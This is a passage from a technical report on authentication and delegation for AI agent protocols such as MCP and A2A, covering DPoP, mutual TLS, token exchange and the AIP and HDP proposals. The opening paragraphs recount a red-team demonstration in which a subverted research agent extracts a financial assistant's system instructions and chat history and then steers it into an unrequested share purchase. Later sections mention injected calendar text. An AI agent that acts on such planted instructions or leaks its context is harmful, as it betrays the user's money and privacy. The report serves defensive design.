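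In the first experiment, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarification questions. It obtained the financial assistant's system instructions, tool list, the format for calling each tool, and the whole chat history, including the user's earlier question about an investment portfolio. The financial assistant's log has 17 entries between the news request and the final answer, all of them part of the attack.

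In the second experiment, the research assistant presented its instructions as additional processing requirements, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. An attacker would need to already know which tools the financial assistant had, but could find out using the method from the first experiment. The extra steps were visible in a developer's view of the system, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the news summary.

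Unit 42 built both agents and gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work on a deployed product. The financial assistant could also trade without anyone's approval, which a careful brokerage would not allow. Unit 42 had not seen the attack in real use and stresses that it is not due to a vulnerability in A2A itself.

It also describes MCP as less exposed, because MCP servers generally handle isolated calls and don't use a language model. The difference is only one of degree, since the owner of an MCP server can connect it to one, and Tenet's attack through Sentry needed just one reply.

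### Why authenticating the other agent did not help

If the research assistant had a signed Agent Card, a certificate for mutual TLS and a token issued a minute ago, it would pass every check, because it really is the research assistant. Unit 42 recommends signed cards because they prevent impersonation and leave a reliable record of who took part, but accepts that they do not stop a trusted agent from being subverted. Otsuka and colleagues argue more generally that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

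To buy the shares, the financial assistant authenticated separately to whatever service placed the trade. That service would have received a new order from a known customer's agent, with that agent's own credential. The research assistant never had to identify itself to the service. It was entitled to supply news and had no authority over trades, but the financial assistant acted on its text as if it did. This is another case of the confused deputy, in which nothing checked whether the user had asked for a trade.

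### Whether state handles make theft easier

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that MCP's July revision gave attackers a new target by replacing sessions with state handles, which the model passes from one tool call to the next. Kale reasons that a handle is only a string in the conversation, so anyone who can read or insert text there can exploit it.

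Kale is right that the model now receives more information. The old session ID travelled in an HTTP header, outside the conversation, but a handle has to appear in the conversation itself. An attack like Unit 42's first experiment, which extracted a full chat history, would also have collected any handles in it.

But the specification forbids servers from accepting a handle as a credential. If the server ties each handle to a user, an attacker who learns the handle of somebody's shopping basket cannot use it with their own access token. The same check stops an attacker who plants the handle of their own basket, hoping that the travel agent will put the user's purchases in it, because the user's token does not match that handle.

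Kale proposes validating the handle on every request, which is close to what the specification already recommends. The argument is therefore a fair warning about carelessly implemented servers, but it doesn't prove that the new design is flawed. Such servers may be common, since many live MCP servers require no credential at all.

The rule does not stop the agent itself from misusing a handle. If an attacker plants text that gets the travel agent to pay for a basket the user was saving for later, the handle, the token and the user ID all match. Sessions had the same weakness, since the server would have accepted the payment request from within the user's session.

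### What each defence limits

| Defence | If the agent gives the credential away | If the agent makes the request itself | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-bound token | Stops reuse, unless the key leaks too | No effect | Login services, clients and receiving services must all support it |
| Credential broker | Prevents the leak | Helps only if the broker also restricts requests | One more system to run, with every credential inside |
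| Narrow scopes | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage | More tokens and more interrupted tasks |
| Human confirmation | Helps only if the leak triggers a prompt | Stops the actions it covers, if the user notices the problem | Delays and careless approvals |

If the token from the Claude Code test had been bound to a key, it would have been useless to a thief who lacked the matching private key. However, a coding agent that can read the user's files can leak a private key stored in one of them. A key in separate hardware cannot be copied, but the hardware still signs what the agent's software gives it, including an order for ten shares.

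#### Vaults and brokers

A credential broker, which is a separate program, goes further and keeps the token away from the agent. When the travel agent needs the calendar, it sends the broker a request without a token. The broker checks which agent is calling and whether that agent may use the calendar, attaches the token, and sends the request to an address from its own settings. The reply comes back through the broker. If planted text redirects the travel agent's connection, the attacker receives the agent's requests, which may be sensitive, but not the calendar token.

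A vault that hands the token to the agent on request gives weaker protection. It keeps the token safe in storage, but the agent can leak the token after fetching it.

The broker also needs a way to recognize the agent. If the agent identifies itself with a password, a thief can steal that instead and call the broker. Otsuka and colleagues describe an alternative called SPIFFE, which checks properties of the running program before issuing it a short-lived certificate. HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used store for secrets, has supported SPIFFE since version 1.21. The certificate proves that a trusted program is calling but doesn't guarantee what the program will do next, so a simple broker will attach a valid token to a harmful request. The broker's operator has to prevent this with rules, such as allowing the travel agent to read events but not delete them.

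Brokers also concentrate risk. Drift held the tokens of hundreds of companies in one place, and a company-wide broker would be a similar target. If the broker goes down, every agent that depends on it stops. Someone has to update the broker's list of addresses whenever an agent needs a new service, which is awkward for an agent that chooses its tools while it works.

#### Scopes for the task at hand

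Of the four defences, only scopes limit the damage in both cases. The financial assistant did not need trading permission to fetch news. If it had held a read-only token during that task, the purchase would have failed, and a thief with the same token could not have traded either. The chat history would still have leaked, because the assistant did not need a token to repeat what was already in its context.

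Otsuka and colleagues say that each step in a chain of delegation must narrow the permissions. The demonstration is consistent with that rule, since the research assistant received only a question about news. But it sent instructions back to the financial assistant, which had much broader authority. The agent at the top of the chain therefore also needs narrow permissions for each task.

Limiting an agent's permissions can make it less useful. A user might ask the financial assistant to read the news and buy shares if the news is good. That task needs both permissions, so text planted in the news could trigger the purchase. With narrower scopes, users also see more consent screens, and tasks stop halfway when the agent finds that it needs another permission.

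#### Asking a person

Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence for sensitive actions, if the request reaches the user through a channel the model cannot influence. The software around the model pauses the action and asks for approval in a fixed part of the application or through a notification on the user's phone. The request should take its details, such as "buy 10 shares", from the pending call and not from the model's explanation. In the camera example, the user read a manipulated explanation and approved the higher limit.

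Many leaks don't trigger an approval prompt. Changing Claude Code's settings normally does, but the financial assistant revealed its chat history by answering questions, which looked like ordinary conversation. To catch such leaks, Unit 42 suggests comparing each incoming message with the user's original request and ending the session if the two diverge. An order to buy shares is clearly unrelated to a request for news, but a clarification question is much harder to flag. A stricter comparison would also interrupt legitimate agents that need more information.

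Approval is also slow, and Otsuka and colleagues argue that asking a person for consent cannot keep up with autonomous agents. If an agent makes 400 calls overnight and one in twenty is sensitive, it sends 20 consent requests while the user is asleep. Either the work waits until morning, or the user approves all 20 calls in advance without knowing what the agent will have read before making them.

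## DPoP: tying a token to a key and a request

The stolen Drift tokens worked for whoever held them, as did the login token in the Claude Code test. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a private key. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, released the method as RFC 9449, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023). The client signs a short statement, called a proof, for each request. A thief who has the token but not the key cannot sign a new proof, which prevents most credential reuse by another holder. Preventing replay of the proof itself takes further checks, some of which the standard leaves optional.

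### The key, the fingerprint and the proof

In the calendar example, DPoP works as follows:

1. The travel agent generates a key pair and keeps the private key. It needs no certificate and does not have to register the key anywhere.
2. When it asks the authorization server for an access token, it attaches a proof that contains the public key.
3. The authorization server checks the proof and issues a token that includes a fingerprint of the public key, which is the key's SHA-256 hash. If the token is a string that the calendar server can't read, that server gets the fingerprint by asking the authorization server about the token.
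4. For every call to the calendar server, the travel agent signs a new proof and sends it alongside the token.
5. The calendar server verifies the proof with the public key inside it, then hashes that key and compares the result with the fingerprint in the token.

The comparison in step 5 is essential because anyone can generate a key pair and sign a proof that verifies. Only the fingerprint shows that the token is bound to that key.

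Each field in the proof addresses a different misuse:

| Field | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The type of HTTP request, such as GET or POST | Prevents use with another type of request |
| Address | The web address of the request, without any query part | Prevents use at another server or path |
| Time | When the client signed the proof | Lets the server refuse old proofs |
| Unique identifier | A value that no other proof should share | Lets the server recognize a second copy |
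| Token hash | The SHA-256 hash of the access token | Prevents use with a different token |
| Server nonce | A value the server recently sent to the client, if it uses this option | Limits how long a proof works and prevents proofs made far in advance |

The token hash matters when several tokens share a key. If the travel agent uses one key for two guests' tokens, then without the hash an attacker could take a proof made for one guest's token and use it with the other's.

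In DPoP, the client may put the same server nonce in many proofs until the server replaces it, although a nonce is usually used only once. The unique identifier should be different in each proof.

### A token copied from a log

Suppose the travel agent calls the calendar server at 9:00:00 with a token that expires at 10:00. A badly configured debugging tool logs the whole request, including the token and the proof. The calendar server accepts proofs for 60 seconds. A thief who reads the log could try the following:

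| What the thief presents | Where and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The token alone | Calendar server, 9:00:20 | Refused, because there is no proof |
| The token and a proof signed with the thief's own key | Calendar server, 9:00:20 | Refused, because the fingerprint differs |
| The token and the copied proof | Expenses server, 9:00:20 | Refused, because the address differs |
| The token and the copied proof | Calendar server, 9:00:20 | Accepted, unless the server has recorded the identifier |
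| The token and the copied proof | Calendar server, 9:20:00 | Refused, because the proof is too old |

With an ordinary bearer token, the first attempt would have succeeded, and the thief could have kept calling the calendar server until 10:00. The thief can't update the time or address in the copied proof either, because the signature covers both.

The expenses server would refuse the token even if it failed to check the token's audience. Fett and colleagues write that restricting tokens to an audience has proved "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments, and they consider a key-bound token the more robust protection. But the expenses server has to support DPoP. Under the IETF standard, a server that supports only bearer tokens is expected to ignore the fingerprint and accept the token without a proof. This makes a gradual rollout easier, but the token remains an ordinary bearer token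 at every server that has not been upgraded. A server that supports both kinds must refuse a key-bound token that arrives without a proof.

The copied proof at 9:00:20 is a true replay, and the time limit still leaves the attacker another 40 seconds to use it. The server can block the replay by recording proof identifiers and rejecting repeats. As with AP2's nonce lists, it can delete each identifier once the proof would be too old to pass. The standard describes this check as a very strong protection but notes that it isn't always feasible, for example when several machines behind one address share no records.

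A server nonce helps less against this copy, which keeps working until the server retires the nonce. However, the server can put its own time in the nonce, so an inaccurate clock on the client no longer matters.

The nonce is more useful against proofs prepared in advance. Whoever controls the client can put any timestamp in a proof, including a future one. The standard gives the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a bank computer and uses them later on another machine that never had the key. An unpredictable server nonce prevents this. Without one, the token hash still provides some protection, because nobody can make a proof for a token that hasn't been issued yet. The standard therefore advises services that don't use server nonces to avoid long-lived access tokens.

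The DPoP standard recommends a new proof for each retry, since a server that records proof identifiers would refuse the old one. The new proof does not show that the order is a repeat, so the hotel still needs the purchase identifier to detect that.

### What a valid proof does not cover

An attacker who can run code on the client's machine can usually defeat DPoP, even if separate hardware holds the key. While the client is online, the attacker can have the hardware sign new proofs and use them from another computer. In a browser application, the attacker may also be able to start a new login without the user noticing and tie the resulting tokens to a different key.

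The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request or most of its headers. Fett and colleagues left these out to keep DPoP simple, because programs that handle an HTTP message in transit can reformat it and break a signature over the whole message. DPoP relies on TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, to protect the rest of the request. TLS protects data only between the two ends of a connection, so a proxy that decrypts the booking order could change the date without invalidating the proof.

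This omission matters more for MCP than for many web services. A calendar service may use one address and method to list events and another to delete them, so their proofs would differ. An MCP server normally receives all its tool calls at one address by the same method, and the proof does not cover the tool's name. An MCP server using DPoP therefore has more reason to record identifiers, and it still has to limit each token's scopes.

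DPoP also does not help when planted text misleads the agent, because the agent's own software then signs a valid proof for the harmful request. More generally, Otsuka and colleagues point out that DPoP governs who holds a token but not which actions the token authorizes.

### Mutual TLS and HTTP message signatures

In an ordinary HTTPS connection, only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client presents one too and proves that it holds the matching private key. In *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, the authorization server ties the token to the client's certificate, and the resource server checks that the client used the same certificate for the connection. The request carries no separate proof that a thief could copy from a log. The connection also protects the request body,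 and the DPoP standard describes TLS-based methods as having strong message integrity and replay protection.

Proxies are the main difficulty with mutual TLS. Many services run behind a load balancer that ends the client's encrypted connection and opens another to the application. The application never sees the client's certificate, so the load balancer has to pass on its details in a header. It must also delete any such header that a caller sends, or the caller could claim to hold someone else's certificate. A company proxy that decrypts outgoing traffic for inspection usually breaks mutual TLS, because it does not have the client's private key. In browser applications, the way browsers ask users to choose a certificate is also awkward.

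DPoP works through both kinds of proxy because the proof is in an ordinary header. The application has to compare the address in the proof with its own public address, since the proxy may have forwarded the request to an internal one. A proxy that can read the request can also copy the proof, which is another reason to record each proof's identifier.

*HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421; Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) lets the sender choose which parts of a message to sign. For a hotel order, the signature could cover the method, the address, selected headers and a hash of the body. The sender can leave out parts that a proxy is likely to alter, so that the signature stays valid when they change. But the two sides have to agree on which parts must be signed. If the sender omits the body's hash and the hotel doesn't require it, someone can change the body without invalidating the signature.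 To catch replays, the verifier needs the same time limits and records as with DPoP.

| | Mutual TLS | DPoP | HTTP message signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the client's key protects | The connection | The method, address, time and choice of token | The parts the sender signs |
| Request body | Protected until the connection ends | Not protected | Protected if the sender signs its hash |
| Link between token and key | The token's tie to a certificate | A fingerprint of the key | None, unless another standard supplies one |
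| Behind a proxy that ends TLS | The proxy must pass on the certificate details | Works if the application knows its public address | Works if the proxy leaves the signed parts unchanged |

DPoP is the most practical of these for a travel agent that picks its tools while it works, because the agent can generate a key without arranging certificates with unfamiliar services. Mutual TLS is better suited to a permanent link between two companies that control their proxies. Message signatures suit cases where the hotel needs to prove later what an order contained, and an operator can combine them with either of the other two.

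*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an individual proposal from August, takes the signature approach further by putting each MCP message in a signed envelope with replay protection. The envelope would cover the tool name and arguments, which a DPoP proof omits. Clients and servers would have to support the envelope to get this protection.

### Where DPoP stands in MCP and A2A

MCP does not yet have a finished DPoP specification. In March, the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap listed the DPoP proposal, SEP-1932, as work "on the horizon", meaning the maintainers would review it as time allowed. By August it had become a priority, and the Model Context Protocol team planned to finalize it and drive its adoption.

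Progress since then appears slow. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap of 16 November, the working group responsible for DPoP was still forming. In late November, the protocol's index of proposals, which included accepted and final ones, did not list SEP-1932. The maintainers have moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and accepted proposals must be final by mid-January. DPoP could still make the March release, but the schedule is tight.

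The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security rules currently require secure token storage but do not mention DPoP. Neither of the protocol's two official authorization extensions is for DPoP; one is for programs that log in as themselves, and the other is for companies that manage access centrally. Some developers have started work on DPoP support without waiting for the specification. In February, GitHub contributor nypdmax (2026) proposed optional DPoP support for the MCP Python SDK as part of a larger change to how clients log in.

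A2A lets operators use DPoP but has no separate security scheme type for it. According to Google Cloud's documentation, an Agent Card can declare five types: API keys, HTTP authentication, OAuth, OpenID Connect and mutual TLS. An agent can therefore declare mutual TLS directly. A client can still discover DPoP support from an authorization server's metadata, or from a resource server's response when it refuses a request and requires a proof. But two companies may both follow A2A correctly even though only one of them supports DPoP.

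DPoP is already used in production outside agent protocols. WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) reports that the social network Bluesky requires it, and that FAPI 2.0, a security profile for banking and other sensitive services, accepts it as one of two ways to constrain tokens. It is unclear how common DPoP is among agents, because the study of 119 MCP logins did not test for it and there appears to be no published count of MCP servers or A2A agents that require it.

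### The case for short-lived bearer tokens

Some developers would rather issue bearer tokens that expire within minutes. These need no proofs, fingerprints or shared records, and every existing OAuth server can accept them. *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026), an essay on how MCP's security has developed, attributes the protocol's early success to its simplicity, since a developer could write a script and start a server without authorization or sessions. It argues that each later security measure brought back complexity the designers had deliberately avoided.

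The cost is highest for agents that start and stop quickly. Suppose a travel agent splits a search among 200 sub-agents that each run for 20 seconds and make one call to the same server. If they share a bearer token, the job takes one token request and 200 calls. If each sub-agent has its own DPoP key, they need 200 token requests. If each must also obtain its own server nonce, the server refuses its first call and supplies the nonce for a second, which makes 400 calls. The total rises from 201 requests to 600. (A long-running agent pays much less, because the server can include the next nonce in a successful reply.)

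Most of the work in using DPoP is in upgrading servers, sharing records of identifiers between machines and finding out why a proof failed. The keys themselves add little work, since a computer can create one in a fraction of a millisecond and a sub-agent can delete its key when it stops. Key management is a stronger objection to mutual TLS when somebody has to issue and renew certificates.

A shared bearer token can also leak from any of 200 places, and the server can't tell which sub-agent made a call. Otsuka and colleagues argue that DPoP is especially valuable for agents because their tokens tend to last longer and pass through more untrusted intermediaries, tool servers and sub-agents. A five-minute lifetime makes a token useless to someone who reads a log the next day, but a malicious tool server can use the token within seconds at any other server that doesn't check its audience.

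Workload Identity Federation would make short-lived tokens more practical for agents that run in the cloud. The cloud platform gives each running program a short-lived signed token that identifies it, so nobody has to store a permanent API key with the agent. MCP's proposal for it, SEP-1933, dates from December 2025 and is on the same roadmap as DPoP. Workload Identity Federation leaves fewer long-lived secrets for an attacker to steal, but anyone who copies a short-lived token can still use it until it expires.

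The DPoP standard also lets the authorization server bind only the refresh token to a key and keep issuing ordinary bearer access tokens. This is a compromise for clients with no credentials of their own, such as a program on a laptop. The MCP servers then need no changes, and a thief who copies the refresh token cannot use it without the key. The access tokens should still be short-lived.

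## Signed delegation chains: AIP, HDP and the standards drafts

A token bound with DPoP shows that the caller holds a particular key, but not how the caller came to act for the user. This matters when one agent hands work to another. Suppose a user asks the travel agent program to find a free weekend in May. The travel agent gives the job to a scheduling agent, which calls the calendar tool.

The simplest design passes the user's access token along with the task. The calendar tool then receives a valid token that names the user but doesn't show whether the travel agent, the scheduling agent or somebody else made the request, or which task it belongs to. The scheduling agent also gets every permission in the token. If the user allowed the travel agent to delete events, the scheduling agent can delete them too, although it only needs to read one month of the calendar.

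Binding the token to the travel agent's key would prevent this, but then the scheduling agent couldn't use the calendar. It needs its own credential, with fewer permissions and a record of who delegated the work.

### Token exchange, hop by hop

OAuth token exchange, introduced in the first section, is the standard way to get such a credential. If one company runs all these programs behind one authorization server, it works as follows:

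1. The travel agent calls the scheduling agent with a token that names the user as its subject and the travel agent as the current actor.
2. The scheduling agent sends the authorization server that token and a second one that proves its own identity. It names the calendar tool as the target and asks for read access.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens. The first may also list who is allowed to act for the user, in which case the server can refuse anyone else.
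4. The server issues a new token for the calendar tool with read access only. Its subject is still the user, the current actor is the scheduling agent, and the travel agent appears inside that entry as an earlier actor.
5. The calendar tool checks the new token and decides whether this agent may read this user's calendar.

If the scheduling agent leaves out the second token, the result can only be impersonation, and the calendar tool sees just the user.

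The server can narrow the permissions at each exchange, but the standard does not require it to. Clients can also ask for too much by accident, because a request for several permissions at several services covers every combination. An agent that wants to read a calendar and send an email might ask for "read" and "send" at both services, which would also request permission to read the user's mail and send calendar invitations. A separate exchange for each service would avoid this.

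Jones and colleagues make the record of earlier actors informational only, so the calendar tool must ignore it when deciding on access. A company that distrusts one agent therefore has to block it at the authorization server. The agents also don't sign their own entries, so the record is only as reliable as the server that wrote it.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain across several exchanges. It proposes six profiles, some of which hide part of the chain from the receiving service.

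### Where the standards drafts stand

Token exchange is a finished standard, but the newer documents that build on it are still drafts. The most advanced, *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), describes a short-lived token that carries the details of one request from program to program inside one organization. When a guest asks to change reservation 5012, the hotel's entry point exchanges the guest's access token for a transaction token that names the guest and the reservation. Every internal program passes this token on unchanged. The database can then check whether the reservation belongs to that guest, which was the missing check in the hotel's confused deputy problem.

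A transaction token may not carry more permissions than the original token, and it should last for minutes at most. The draft states that it "is not resistant to replay attacks". A program can record the transaction's identifier and refuse a second request that carries it, but this would also block legitimate transactions that call the program twice. The version of 30 July 2026 has the consensus of the working group, which planned to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December.

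*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) handles calls between organizations through the employer's identity provider, the system that manages employee logins. Suppose an employee's agent needs messages from an outside chat service that the employee logs in to through the employer. The agent sends the identity provider proof that the employee has logged in, and gets back a signed grant addressed to the chat service's authorization server. It then exchanges the grant at that server for an access token. The employee sees no consent screen, because the two organizations' policies decide whether to allow the access.

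The agent must not reuse the grant at a different authorization server. Binding the grant to a key with DPoP is optional. The draft also lets the agent send a token that identifies an additional actor, such as a sub-agent, but leaves later extensions to define how that token is handled. It warns that a carelessly designed extension could let a client pair a valid user token with an unrelated actor's token and overstate that actor's authority. As of 22 October, the latest version was dated 21 May, and the working group had not finished the draft.

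This grant is a special case of the method in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026). The transaction token draft recommends that more general method when a call leaves the organization. Two individual drafts propose ways to fill the remaining gap. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would record acting agents consistently in all these kinds of token, and *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would add the agent to transaction tokens. Anyone can submit an individual draft, so neither has the standing of a working group document.

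The IETF's WIMSE group works on the more basic problem of how one running program proves its identity to another. Its drafts cover mutual TLS, HTTP signatures and a proof token that, like DPoP, needs a new signature for each request. An individual draft called AIMS combines this work with SPIFFE and OAuth to authenticate agents. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production, but when they wrote in April, the security section of AIMS still read "TODO Security".

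Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, was at an even earlier stage. In February 2026 the agency published a concept paper with five focus areas, including agent authentication and controls on prompt injection. Otsuka and colleagues found that, as of April, it contained no implementation guidance. A US initiative also launched in February is meant to produce standards for these areas.

### AIP: a token that each agent can narrow

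Token exchange needs an authorization server at every hop. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which an agent itself narrows a token by adding a signed block. The agent can then delegate without first finding an authorization server that both organizations trust. This is a better argument for AIP than Prakash's objection that OAuth token exchange leaves "no record of the original authorization chain", which overlooks the nested actors described above.

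In the paper's example, a main agent asks a specialist to research climate policy with a search tool:

| Block | Signed by | Tools | Spending limit | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The user's system | Search and email | $5.00 | At most three delegations, 30-minute lifetime |
| Delegation | The main agent | Search | $1.00 | The purpose of the research |
| Completion | The specialist | None added | None added | A hash of the result and the reported cost |

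The specialist sends the first two blocks with its call. The search server looks up the public key of the user's system, verifies every signature and checks that the call is within the limits of every block. A new block can therefore only remove permissions. If the specialist adds a block that allows email, a call to the email tool still fails, because the main agent's block allows only search.

The specialist can add the completion block when it finishes. By default, nobody else confirms what it reports there.

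Prakash calls these credentials Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens. The server checks each call against the tools the token allows, and every delegation must state a purpose. But none of the fields listed in the paper identifies an individual call, so the specialist could use one token for 50 searches. The token is bound to a task and a set of tools, although its name suggests it is bound to a single call.

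AIP adds little delay. In tests, an average MCP call took 0.30 milliseconds without authentication, 0.48 with a chained token and 0.52 with a simpler format for a single hop. In ten runs of a two-agent task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP took 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds, or less than 0.1%, and the language model took nearly all the rest. Because everything ran on one machine, these results leave out the delay of fetching an unfamiliar signer's key over the internet. Each delegation also adds 340 to 380 bytes.

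### HDP: a signed record of who asked

Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, starts from a different need. After an agent has acted, somebody may have to establish which person authorized the action. The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) records this but leaves it to applications to enforce permissions. In the calendar example, it works as follows:

1. The system that issues tokens and the software that runs the agents agree on a session ID.
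2. The user approves the task. The issuer creates a token with the user's identity, the session ID, an expiry time and a description of what the user allowed, and signs it.
3. Each agent that handles the job adds a hop, which is a numbered entry with the agent's identity, the time and a summary of the action.
4. The signature on each hop covers the issuer's original signature and all the earlier hops.
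5. The calendar tool checks the signatures, the numbering, the expiry time and any limit on the number of hops. It also checks that the session ID in the token matches its own current session.

If somebody changes the travel agent's entry from "read May" to "delete May", the signature on that hop and all later ones no longer match. The calendar tool needs only the issuer's public key, the session ID and the time to check the whole chain, so it can do this offline.

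Version 0.1 takes a significant shortcut by signing every hop with the issuer's key. A valid hop therefore proves that the issuer recorded it, but not that the scheduling agent took part. In AIP, each agent signs its own block. Dalugoda plans to add separate keys for agents in version 0.2.

HDP is meant to withstand attackers who plant instructions, read tokens in transit, replay them in other sessions or try to forge entries. It excludes attackers who can do any of the following:

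- Use the issuer's private key
- Break the signature or hash algorithm
- Interfere with how the session is set up

Every signature scheme assumes that its algorithms are sound. The assumption about the private key is riskier here, because one key protects both the user's approval and every hop. Anyone who stole it could forge a complete history, including the approval. The Drift and Klue thefts showed that attackers target the places where companies keep their credentials. The session assumption also matters because most of HDP's replay protection depends on the session ID.

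### Four questions for both protocols

| Question | AIP | HDP |
|---|---|---|
| Can a thief reuse a captured token before it expires? | Yes | Yes, within its session |
| Can a thief use it elsewhere? | Possibly, at another server with a tool of the same name | Not in another session, if the verifier knows its own session ID |
| Can the user withdraw a grant midway? | No working mechanism | Only by ending the session, if every tool finds out |
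| Does the chain show that the user wanted the action? | No | No |

#### Reuse in time

Prakash writes that the token alone does not prevent replay within its lifetime, and relies mainly on encryption in transit and nonces to prevent it. A thief who copies a 30-minute token after ten minutes can use it for another 20. The paper reports that AIP rejected all 600 attempts in its attack tests, but the 100 replay attempts used tokens that had expired a minute earlier, so the tests did not cover replay of a token that is still valid.

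An HDP token lasts 24 hours by default, which gives a thief much longer. Dalugoda recommends minutes for sensitive work.

A server could close most of this gap by requiring the last agent in the chain to sign each call along with a fresh value, as with DPoP. AIP already gives every agent a key for this, but HDP would first have to add its planned agent keys. The server would also have to record the values it has seen.

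#### Reuse elsewhere

AIP lists no audience field to name the server a token is meant for. Another server might therefore accept a token that allows a tool called "search" if it has a tool of that name and trusts the user's system. The fix, as with OAuth tokens, is to add an audience field and have each server check it.

HDP's session check rejects a token reused in a different session, but it does not stop a malicious tool from presenting the token to another tool in the same session. HDP can list the tools the user authorized, but the application has to enforce that list.

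The check also works only if the tool gets its session ID from somewhere other than the incoming token, because otherwise it would compare the token with itself. MCP dropped its sessions in July 2026, so an MCP server would have to get the ID from the software that runs the agents.

#### Withdrawing a grant

If the user approves a task at 9:00 and changes their mind at 9:10, the 30-minute AIP token still works until 9:30, and an HDP token with the default lifetime works until 9:00 the next day. AIP lets an agent's identity file point to a list of revoked keys, but no reference implementation enforces a check of that list. HDP lets the user issue a replacement token that names the old one, but a tool that has received only the old token cannot detect that it has been replaced.

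Both designs let a tool check permission without contacting a central service, and accept that the tool then cannot detect that the user has withdrawn it. According to Dalugoda, the rival Intent Provenance Protocol makes agents consult a central registry before every action. This allows prompt revocation, but all the agents then depend on the registry being available.

#### Whether the user wanted the action

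Suppose hidden instructions in a calendar invitation lead the scheduling agent to collect the user's medical appointments. The agent has permission to read the calendar, so the call passes the permission check. AIP requires a stated purpose for each delegation but checks only that the field isn't empty.

If an agent acts without recording anything, HDP may show a missing hop, which would help an investigator later. Dalugoda acknowledges that the protocol alone cannot detect when a misled agent records a hop with a false summary.

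### Narrowing and revoking authority across organizations

Both proposals assume that the agents and tools understand the same permissions, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that services lack a shared vocabulary for permissions. If a travel company calls a permission "schedule access" and the calendar provider calls it "view events", software cannot tell whether one is narrower than the other. Otsuka and colleagues also found no deployed protocol that could prove which person authorized an action at the third or fourth hop.

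The comparison is even harder between A2A agents. AGNTCY notes that an A2A request has no field that names the skill it invokes, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the message text. The agent therefore has no definite value to check against a rule that allows only "search". AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation. The receiving agent would use that declaration only to further limit what the caller may do, because otherwise a caller could claim permissions it doesn't have.

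A system can also lose the limits of a permission when it turns the permission into a credential. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one approved summary to Alice. If the resulting credential contains only "may send mail", the mail service can validate it correctly and still send the summary to Bob. Adding signatures would not help, because the credential that the service checks doesn't include the recipient.

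#### Shared limits

No single token can enforce a limit that applies to the whole task. In AP2's double-spend problem, each purchase can be within its own limit while the total exceeds what the user allowed. Similarly, a main agent using AIP with a $5.00 limit could give ten sub-agents $1.00 each, and every token would be valid even though they total $10.00. Prakash leaves enforcing the total to the software that runs the agents.

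Zhou and Zhang's remedy is a shared record in which each agent reserves part of the limit before spending. Checking the remaining limit and reserving part of it must happen in one step so that two agents can't both take the last dollar. Retries complicate this because an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the order or choosing another seller. The new attempt then lacks the purchase identifier that would reveal it as a repeat.

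#### Telling everyone about a withdrawal

An operator within one organization can at least stop the authorization server from issuing new tokens. When several organizations are involved, someone also has to notify every service that holds or accepts an old token. In Parecki and colleagues' example messages, the employer's grant lasts 1,000 seconds, but an access token obtained through such a grant lasts 24 hours. If the employer withdrew permission after one hour, the token could still work for another 23 hours unless someone told the chat service.

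Otsuka and colleagues describe the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP), in which a login service alerts subscribed services as soon as it revokes a token or detects a stolen credential. The services have to subscribe in advance, which is difficult to arrange for an agent that chooses its partners during a task.

AGNTCY's identity service instead evaluates its rules at every call, so a rule change can take effect on the next call, even while the token is still valid. But these rules set an agent's general permissions and can't limit it to one task. AGNTCY has published an example of a token that would name the user, two agents, the task and a single permitted action, but it doesn't yet issue such tokens.

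Revocation can also remove access that an agent still needs. For example, the scheduling agent might work for both the travel agent and an expenses agent when the user withdraws only the travel task. Zhou and Zhang describe a proposal called VERA that cancels one link in the delegation chain and keeps the agent's access as long as another valid path to it remains. To apply this across companies, someone would need a record of all their delegations. That would be difficult, since only 24.4% of organizations in a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues reported full visibility into how their agents communicate with each other.

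Even a prompt revocation may come too late, depending on how far the work has progressed:

| State of the work | What revocation can do |
|---|---|
| The agent has not yet read the data | Block the read |
| The agent has submitted an order | Nothing by itself, since the seller must also agree to cancel |
| The order timed out with no reply | Block a retry, without showing whether the first attempt succeeded |
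| A partner has received the data | Nothing to recall it |

Zhou and Zhang advise keeping a record of a timed-out order and treating the item as possibly bought until the seller confirms what happened. If the agent frees the part of the limit held for that order too early, another agent may buy the item again.
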